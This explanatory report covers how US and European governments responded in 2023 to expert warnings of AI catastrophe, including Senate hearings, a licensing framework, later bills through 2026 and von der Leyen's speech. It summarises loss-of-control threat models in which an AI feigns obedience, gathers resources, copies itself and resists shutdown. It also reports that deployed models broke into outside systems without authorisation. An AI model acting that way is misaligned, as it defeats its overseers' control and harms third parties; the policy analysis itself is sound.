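# US and European Government Statements on AI Regulation in Late 2023, After Experts Warned of Catastrophe

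## The 2023 warnings and the rules governments already had

Between September and December 2023, governments in the United States and Europe set out how they meant to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). President Biden signed an executive order, senators held hearings and closed forums, Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, and the European Union's institutions reached a political agreement on the AI Act. In the preceding months, many of the field's best-known researchers and the heads of several companies building the most capable systems had publicly warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or, in the extreme case, human extinction.

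They were mainly concerned about *foundation models*, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, is the standard example. It can hold a conversation, write software or summarise a contract. British officials preferred the term *frontier AI* for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. The people raising the alarm mostly worried about GPT-4's successors rather than GPT-4 itself.

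### Four warnings

On 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind modern AI. The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and the total eventually passed 31,000.

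The signatories objected that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, not even their builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. If the companies would not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also asked for measures that would outlast the six-month pause: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it was not seeking to ban AI research in general or products already on the market.

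"More powerful than GPT-4" would make a poor legal threshold. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what the phrase covered. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size. Regulators later turned to *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²³, FLOP. Training compute appeals to regulators mainly because developers can calculate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

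The laboratories did not pause. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, left Google at the age of 75 and said he partly regretted his life's work. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* reports that he was worried partly because many copies of one model can learn separately and share the results at once, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. He also feared "bad actors". Days later he told a conference that someone would eventually give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and that such a system would soon find that gaining control helps with almost any other goal. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* adds his argument that a system much cleverer than people would not need hands, because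 it could persuade people to act for it.

Hinton's warnings that week were alarming, but he asked governments for very little and gave legislators nothing to draft. He opposed halting AI development, partly because he thought China would take a big lead if the United States stopped, and he called himself an expert on the science rather than on policy. He thought governments were responsible for making sure developers gave enough thought to stopping AI from "going rogue". By Brown's account, he told the conference that he had no easy remedy and could only urge people to think hard about whether one existed.

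On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the chief executives of three leading AI laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign. Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories that day at more than 350.

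The *Statement on AI Risk* was deliberately short. On the page that hosts it, the centre explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted them to see how many others shared that concern. A single sentence also let people sign who agreed on little else. Hinton, who opposed a pause, signed alongside Bengio, who had asked for one, and three executives of competing companies. But the sentence contained no account of how extinction might happen, no estimate of its likelihood and no request to any government. The signatures were good evidence that people close to the technology took the possibility seriously, but not evidence about whether they were right.

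Bengio, Russell and Amodei described their concerns to a Senate subcommittee in July. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest version of the scientists' case. Published on 24 October, six days before Biden signed his order, it explained how AI could cause a catastrophe and listed demands. The paper had 24 authors, including Russell, Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and four researchers at Chinese universities, among them the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao.

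They described two main routes to catastrophe. One is misuse: criminals, terrorists or states use a capable model to break into computer systems, manipulate the public or make a pathogen that could start a pandemic. The other is *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot correct or stop. The argument for it runs in steps:

1. Companies are building systems that plan and act in the world on their own, because such systems are useful.
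2. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue complex human values, so some will end up with goals their makers did not intend, the more so if competition leads companies to skimp on testing.
3. A capable system with the wrong goal has reason to win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself to other servers, since all of these help it avoid interference.
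4. If it does these things skilfully enough, people cannot stop it.

Bengio and colleagues also described a variant that doesn't require AI systems to scheme. In this scenario, companies and armies hand decisions over to AI because human checking is slow and expensive, and those that keep checking lose to rivals that have stopped.

The argument depends most on its second and fourth steps. A sceptic can accept that today's methods are unreliable and still expect them to improve as the systems do, or can doubt that a machine would ever get around every human safeguard. The authors conceded that some of the failures they feared, such as a system pretending to obey, had so far appeared only in theoretical models. They also did not claim to know when general AI systems would outperform people in many critical fields, but they asked readers to take seriously the possibility that it would happen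 "within this decade or the next".

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" called on regulators to require companies to register models and report incidents, protect whistleblowers, monitor the use of supercomputers, and get access to advanced systems before release to test them for dangerous abilities. It said developers should be legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable future models, it said governments should be ready to license development (that is, to forbid it without a regulator's permission), pause it, and require security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers. It recommended leaving small, predictable models and academic research largely free of regulation. It also called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical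 use.

### The objection about present harms

Other AI researchers, including some whose work the March letter had cited, thought these warnings were a distraction. One such work was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the four replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative working conditions. Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* that the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed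 these recommendations.

This criticism combines two complaints. One is that legislators who spend time on imagined superintelligence have less time for problems such as biased hiring tools. The other is that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts blame from the companies that sell AI to the machines. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, instead told Reuters that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to worsen existential threats, since systems already in use could influence decisions about nuclear war or climate change.

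The camps overlapped more than their quarrel suggests. More than 250 members of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic meeting on algorithmic harm, signed a statement urging policymakers to use the tools that already existed for auditing and restraining AI. Gebru signed it, and so did David Krueger, a co-author of the October paper. In August, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* for discussing both kinds of harm. Jan Brauner co-wrote the October paper, and Alan Chan signed the FAccT statement. Bengio and colleagues also denied that it was "a question of either/or", arguing that registration, testing and liability help against both.

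*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the objection in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, however, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect was borderline after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

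So the public can apparently worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, treats whether funders and regulators can do the same as an open question. The question is hard to settle because the objection rests on a chain of causes. Critics held, for instance, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could explain both the investment and the alarm. Specialists do not agree on a single main danger either. In the survey for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by disinformation with 22.1%. Kamala Harris, the US vice president,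 gave her own answer to the dispute in London in November 2023.

### European and American rules by August 2023

The European Union already had a draft AI law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal grew out of a 2020 Commission white paper and had nothing to do with extinction. According to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, it aimed to make Europe a hub for trustworthy AI while protecting fundamental rights.

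The Commission based the draft on EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a toy or a lift meets set requirements before selling it. The strictness of the rules depended on a system's use. The draft banned a few uses outright, such as social scoring by public authorities and, with some exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. It classed other uses as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, marks exams, assesses creditworthiness or helps run critical infrastructure. Providers of those systems would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment before sale. For a third group, including chatbots and deepfakes, the draft required only that people be told they were dealing with AI. It placed no new obligations on other systems, though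 the Commission encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

Foundation models fit this scheme badly. A regulator can look up a hiring tool's purpose in a list, but GPT-4 has thousands of uses, and its developer may not know most of them. A model that could help someone design a pathogen would not have counted as high-risk for that ability alone. The European Parliament tried to address this with amendments in June 2023.

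Those amendments still needed the agreement of the Council, which represents the member governments and has equal say with the Parliament over a law of this kind. Each body first adopts its own version. Their negotiators then meet the Commission behind closed doors to agree on a single text, in a process called a *trilogue*. The AI Act had reached that stage by August 2023.

The United States had no general AI statute and was not close to enacting one. Federal agencies could apply the laws they already enforced, so employers were as liable for discriminating through software as for doing it in person. The administration had also published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a list of nonbinding principles, and the federal standards institute, NIST, had issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. None of this required a company to test a new foundation model for dangerous abilities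 or to tell the government that it was training one.

What the White House did have was promises. On 21 July Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in full. The companies would:

- put new models through *red-teaming*, structured attempts to make a model behave harmfully so that its flaws come to light before others exploit them;
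- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

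The red-teaming promise addressed the scientists' fears most directly. The companies agreed to test whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons or with cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself. But this promise, like the others about particular models, applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so the companies had not promised these tests for any model then on the market. The document named no outside auditor and set no penalty for a breach. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" and said that new laws and enforcement would have to follow.

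Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the White House changed the scope for this round, measuring new models against a company's own most advanced model instead of the industry's best. This mattered because several of these companies were well behind the frontier and might never have released a model that the July wording covered.

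The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action" and confirmed that the administration was preparing an *executive order*, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. An executive order has legal force, but it can use only powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted, so it could not create a licensing system for AI without that existing authority. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way.

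## Senate hearings and the proposal to license advanced AI

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to create a licensing system for advanced AI. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law that a federal agency should license any AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted models to be tested for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet, and audited by outside experts. Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

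Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened the May hearing with a recording of his own cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He later quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested then that Altman might have had jobs in mind, but ten weeks later he was talking about extinction himself.

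### The hearing of 25 July

The subcommittee met again four days after the White House announced the first voluntary commitments. The witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all of whom had signed the extinction statement. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal said his constituents were frightened of an out-of-control machine copying itself and perhaps creating pandemic viruses, by design or by mistake. He said the witnesses' written testimony reinforced those fears, and he spoke of "potentially even human extinction". He called the companies' promises "unspecific and unenforceable". He had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency, and he wanted it both to write rules and to pay for research into countermeasures, for example against a system that resists attempts to switch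 it off.

Hawley did not mention extinction in his opening remarks. His four priorities for legislation were workers, children, consumers and national security. His idea of a dystopia was a world in which two or three corporations control AI and behave like governments. He asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, AI's dependence on chips made in Taiwan, and Kenyan contractors who had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. A regulator with power over the big AI companies could serve both his purposes and Blumenthal's, which probably explains why both men signed the same outline. The outline would therefore have to cover a great deal besides catastrophe.

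Amodei spent most of his opening statement on biological weapons. Some steps in making them require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, which helps protect the public. Over six months, Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had studied how far AI could supply that knowledge. They found that the tools of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would fill in all the missing steps and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. When Hawley asked for priorities at the end of the hearing, Amodei told the senators to aim for 2025 or 2026, and said there was even some chance that the danger would arrive in 2024.

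He described the finding without giving figures, and the forecast assumed that models would keep improving at the same pace. But it included a mechanism and a date, which gave the senators something to legislate about. He asked Congress to protect the supply of advanced chips and to stop thieves from stealing finished models. He said new models should have to pass safety tests before release, some run by third parties and by the government's own security experts. He also wanted funding for research into measuring the risk, because if nobody could measure it, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one did the work, provided it happened fast.

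Of the witnesses, Bengio asked for licences most directly. He said human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away, and that the shorter estimate worried him because governments would need longer than that to prepare. He thought a government could act on who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems' goals match human intentions, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world. Licensed developers would have standard duties to assess and reduce harm, and would have to admit independent auditors. He preferred an agency to a detailed statute because nobody could know in 2023 what rules the country would need in 2026. He estimated that good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but he did not show the calculation at the hearing, so this is best read as a rough judgement. He also said some people would ignore the rules, so he wanted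 several secure laboratories, under multilateral oversight, to work on defences.

Russell also supported licensing and an agency, but he put more weight on recalls. Under his plan, a system that broke into other computers or copied itself would trigger a compulsory kill switch. If a system defamed a real person or helped a terrorist build a biological weapon, the regulator would order it off the market until the company could show that the system would never do so again. A company could go bankrupt before then, and Russell intended that risk to give companies a strong reason to find out how their systems work, or to redesign them so that they can be understood. By his figures, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into start-ups pursuing general AI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and no public research programme could match that.

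A recall comes after the harm. Amodei said he would rather have tests that kept dangerous systems from being released, but he expected the tests to eventually pass an unsafe system, so he wanted both tests and recalls. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, remembered how many consumers ignored recalls. In 2023 companies had no duty to tell anyone about alarming failures they discovered in their own models, and all the witnesses agreed that companies should have to report serious incidents.

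### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 8 September the two senators released their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, which the Office of Sen. Blumenthal published. It was an outline rather than a bill, with a few hundred words under five headings.

The senators' first proposal was licensing. Companies would have to register with a new independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and would also monitor AI's effects on employment. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general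 enforce the law alongside the oversight body.

Under the second heading, legal accountability, both the oversight body and private citizens could sue AI companies over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other legally recognised harms. Congress would also state that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, does not apply to AI. It was unclear in 2023 whether a company could claim this protection for text written by its own chatbot. Blumenthal and Hawley had already introduced a separate bill on this point. It mattered to Hawley, who had argued in July that rights mean nothing to people who can't go to court to enforce them.

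The third part, on national security, called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips away from China, Russia and other adversaries. The fourth, on transparency, would require developers to disclose essential facts about their training data and about their models' limits, accuracy and safety. Users would have a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system, providers would watermark deepfakes or otherwise disclose them, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents. The last part, on consumers and children, called for control over personal data, strict limits on generative AI for children, and a right to human review when a machine makes an important decision about someone.

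Blumenthal and Hawley did not define a "sophisticated" model. They gave GPT-4 as an example, but no measure, such as training compute or a score on a test of dangerous abilities, that a company could use to tell whether its next model would need a licence. They also did not say whether a company would need permission before training a model or only before releasing it, or what safety test result would lead to a refusal. The last omission matters because the senators asked developers to maintain a testing programme, which a company could do even if its model failed the tests. Amodei had asked for tests that a model must pass.

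The September outline also left out some of the July testimony about loss of control. In July, Blumenthal had used the phrase "safety brakes" for a way to shut down a model spreading like a virus. In September, the phrase appeared in the part on consumers and children, where the examples were notice of automated decisions and human review. The outline did not include Russell's kill switch or Bengio's countermeasure research, and it did not mention extinction. Nor did it tell the licensing body to test for loss of control, though a competent one might well have done so.

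### The hearing of 12 September

Four days after releasing the framework, Blumenthal and Hawley put it before three witnesses. Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of the year. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the framework a "strong and positive step" and endorsed licences for advanced models and for high-risk uses. He compared this to requiring people to pass a driving test before going on the road. He didn't think one agency could do everything, and said the Food and Drug Administration should still approve drugs and would need to learn how to assess AI for that purpose. He also wanted an emergency brake on any AI system that controls critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

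William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, accepted extra licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors but rejected the fear behind the broader proposal to license advanced AI. "Uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality," he told the senators. He argued that AI is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output, and that the output can do harm only if someone connects it to something harmful. In his view, people will always decide how much power to give AI, and they could stay in control by keeping a human between the model and any action that might do grave damage.

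That is sound advice but a weak prediction. Dally assumed that companies would keep the human in place, but Bengio and colleagues argued the following month that competition might push them not to. Some evidence emerged three years later, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without authorisation, including, in OpenAI's case, American and Australian government websites (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These disclosures show that developers connected models to systems where they could do damage, and that the models then did things nobody had authorised, though none of them was an uncontrollable general intelligence.

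Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued instead that regulation should go further. He thought audits, assessments and certifications were necessary but only "half measures", because companies learn to treat them as boxes to tick without changing their business. He also thought transparency, efforts to reduce bias, and ethical principles were insufficient, since a regulator could understand how a harmful system works and still have no power to stop it, and a system that works equally well on every group might just be a better tool for dominating all of them. He wanted legislators to regulate the design of AI systems, impose duties of loyalty and care on the companies that run them, and ban some uses outright, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and social scoring. Some of these bans resembled ones in the EU's draft AI Act, which the Americans had otherwise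 not followed.

Everyone at the hearing said they opposed half measures, and Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked what the phrase meant for a technology that people could use for anything. Smith conceded that they would have to define it. Much of the framework's licensing part was a half measure by Hartzog's standard, because the four programmes were procedures. The liability part was closer to what he wanted.

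The transcript also shows little agreement beyond the two sponsors. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said senators were "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked as if somebody had designed it on purpose. He expected Congress to take baby steps and proposed one, a bill to tell consumers when a robot had generated what they were reading and who owned the robot. Hawley asked Smith mostly about children and pressed him to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13. At a Commerce subcommittee's AI hearing that same afternoon, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said many of the discussions she had heard focused on "doomsday scenarios," and she warned against losing sight of the benefits, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

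### Would licences protect the big companies?

OpenAI and Microsoft, the most prominent corporate supporters of licensing, were closely linked. Hawley had pointed out in July that Microsoft's reported stake in OpenAI approached 49 percent. When an industry's leading firms ask for a rule that newcomers must satisfy, it is natural to suspect them of trying to keep competitors out. The lawyers, testers and paperwork that a licence requires cost a small company almost as much as a large one, and so take up a larger share of its revenue. Large companies also have the experts whom a regulator will consult when it writes the standards. Dally warned against leaving AI "concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms", and Hawley had called such concentration "the true nightmare".

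Supporters answered that the licence would apply to very few companies. Altman said in May that the rules should leave room for small companies and open-source developers below the threshold. Bengio put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, and a company that can spend that much can afford to apply for a licence. This argument works only if the threshold is narrow and well defined, and the framework's was not. A threshold set at GPT-4's abilities would have covered more developers every year as computing grew cheaper. The other half of the rule, for high-risk uses, could have covered a ten-person company selling facial recognition software.

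Blumenthal admitted that agencies often fall under the control of the industries they regulate. He wanted private lawsuits as a check, because a company that has won over its regulator can still be taken to court. This seems the better of the two replies to the concern about regulatory capture, but it doesn't help small firms that can't afford to apply for a license, and lawsuits also cost money.

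The dispute over open models is harder to settle. Developers of *open models* publish the weights, so anyone can download, alter and run the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, change what it will do and cut off abusers. After publication it can do none of this, as Amodei explained in July, and a recall order would accomplish little. Bengio added that altering a published model is cheap, so somebody without a hundred million dollars could tune one to behave like an internet troll, or worse. The senators had Meta in mind. Blumenthal and Hawley had written to the company about the release of its LLaMA model.

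Bengio had championed open source throughout his career and thought only a tiny fraction of it was dangerous. Amodei said that small and medium open models were not seriously dangerous and that even the largest released so far carried fairly limited risks. Both therefore based their case for restricting open models on what they expected models to be able to do in two or three years. Bengio quoted Geoffrey Hinton asking whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software, and Russell imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets. These analogies assume the point in dispute, because a language model, unlike a bomb, has thousands of uses. Bengio was more persuasive when he suggested that the government define what counts as dangerous, keep the definition up to date, and evaluate large models against it before release. For an open model, the evaluators would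 have to assume that somebody would remove the safeguards.

Dally also argued that American licences would achieve little, because "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development" and developers abroad would carry on. Amodei had told the same subcommittee nearly the opposite, that chips and the equipment that makes them are real bottlenecks in AI production, and that a very large share of the chips pass through Taiwan. Dally's employer sold these chips. The two senators evidently agreed with Amodei, since they paired their licence with export controls. Export controls can slow foreign developers but cannot make them apply for an American licence, so Bengio wanted common international rules that included China.

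### What happened to the proposal

Congress passed no licensing law in 2023 or in the three years after. On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced systems for dangers including loss of control, and would bar developers from deploying such a system unless they took part. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a kind of threshold the 2023 framework lacked. The bill leaves out most of the framework's other provisions and focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, which the senators had left out of the 2023 outline.

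A year later, they were still asking for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had gone public with fears about existential risk. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had indicated that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

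Other attempts that month went no better. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A coalition of advocacy groups objected to any such exchange if it replaced strong state laws with weak federal ones. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published, the groups also insisted that the government, not the companies, should set the safety standards. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Republican senators also blocked two AI safety bills whose sponsors had tried to fast-track them. Mark Warner of Virginia, who sponsored one of them, vowed to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to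 keep pushing AI safety bill*). Bernie Sanders went much further than any licensing scheme with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The most prominent House proposal was the FRONTIER Act, by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The version they introduced on 23 July required audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance,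 *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Scaling the duties by size was one way to address concerns about small companies.

Trahan later revised the bill to let the government block dangerous models and to leave stronger state laws alone. Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, although the two are still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares the revised bill with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and with the SAFE AI Act, by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table compares them with the two earlier proposals by Blumenthal and Hawley.

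| Proposal | Who tests the models | Power to stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Developers, subject to audits by a new oversight body | Through the licence, on terms left open | Outline only |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | A federal evaluation programme | Yes, if the developer does not take part | Not law |
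| FRONTIER Act, revised 2026 | Independent verification organisations | Yes, for dangerous models | Not law; no formal Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act, 2026 | Independent verification organisations | Yes; advanced models need approval before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act, 2026 | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary finds the danger unacceptable | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

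MONITOR is the closest to what Altman asked for in 2023, since companies would need approval to release an advanced model. FRONTIER includes an emergency stop but no binding federal safety standards, and Hartzog would probably consider it a half measure. The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors first released an outline on 19 November, comes closest to meeting Hartzog's objection. Models would have to meet government standards even before a company uses them internally, and developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

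The SAFE AI Act also covers the use of AI to build better AI, which the 2023 framework did not. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. In July 2023 Amodei said Congress had two to three years to prepare, and that time has run out. Any of these bills that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

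## The European Commission president's speech and the call for a global scientific panel

On 13 September 2023, the day after Brad Smith and William Dally testified in Washington, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament in Strasbourg. She was giving her annual State of the Union speech, which the Commission published as *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. AI took up a few minutes of the speech, which also covered farming, Ukraine and Chinese electric cars. She began the AI section with the benefits she expected for healthcare, productivity and the climate. After reading the statement, she said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. She then proposed a global framework with three pillars: guardrails, governance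 and guiding innovation.

### The three pillars

She used "guardrails" to mean the AI Act, which she asked the Parliament and the Council to adopt as soon as possible. Their negotiators were due to meet again on 2 October, according to Mangin's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*. Von der Leyen suggested no new rules and did not mention foundation models.

The Commission president called for a single system of AI supervision in the EU and a global body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The global body would include scientists, technology companies and independent experts, and would advise policymakers on AI's risks and benefits for humanity.

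Under the third pillar, she announced that AI start-ups would be able to train their models on Europe's public supercomputers. Mangin expected the Commission to do this through EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing venture. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said access would cut training times from months or years to days or weeks.

She also wanted companies to follow the AI Act's principles voluntarily before the law took effect, and cited the seven companies that had made promises to the White House. The Commission organised this early compliance as the AI Pact, and more than 100 companies had signed its pledges by late September 2024. The core pledges were to plan how to comply with the Act, identify which of their systems would probably count as high-risk, and teach staff about AI. Unlike the White House commitments, these pledges did not commit companies to test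 whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon.

Three days earlier, in New Delhi, von der Leyen had made much the same proposals to the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, without mentioning extinction. She asked for a global framework and a body like the IPCC, and said the effort would eventually need to reach the wider United Nations. In *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), she described the dangers as "systemic societal risks" and cited as evidence that even AI's "makers and inventors" were asking for regulation. She also said the EU had presented its AI law in 2020, but it did so in 2021.

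### The gap between the danger and the remedy

In Strasbourg, von der Leyen traced the AI Act to a promise in her 2019 political guidelines. But because she quoted the extinction statement and then praised the Act, listeners could easily have thought the Act was a response to the statement. The Next Web (2023) reported that day that people were increasingly worried about job losses, discrimination, surveillance "and even extinction", and that the EU would soon adopt the AI Act to mitigate these threats.

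The Commission's draft did much to address discrimination and surveillance but very little to address extinction, because it classified AI systems by intended use rather than capability. The Parliament's June amendments on foundation models would have narrowed this gap. Von der Leyen could have backed them in the speech, but she only thanked the Parliament and the Council for their work.

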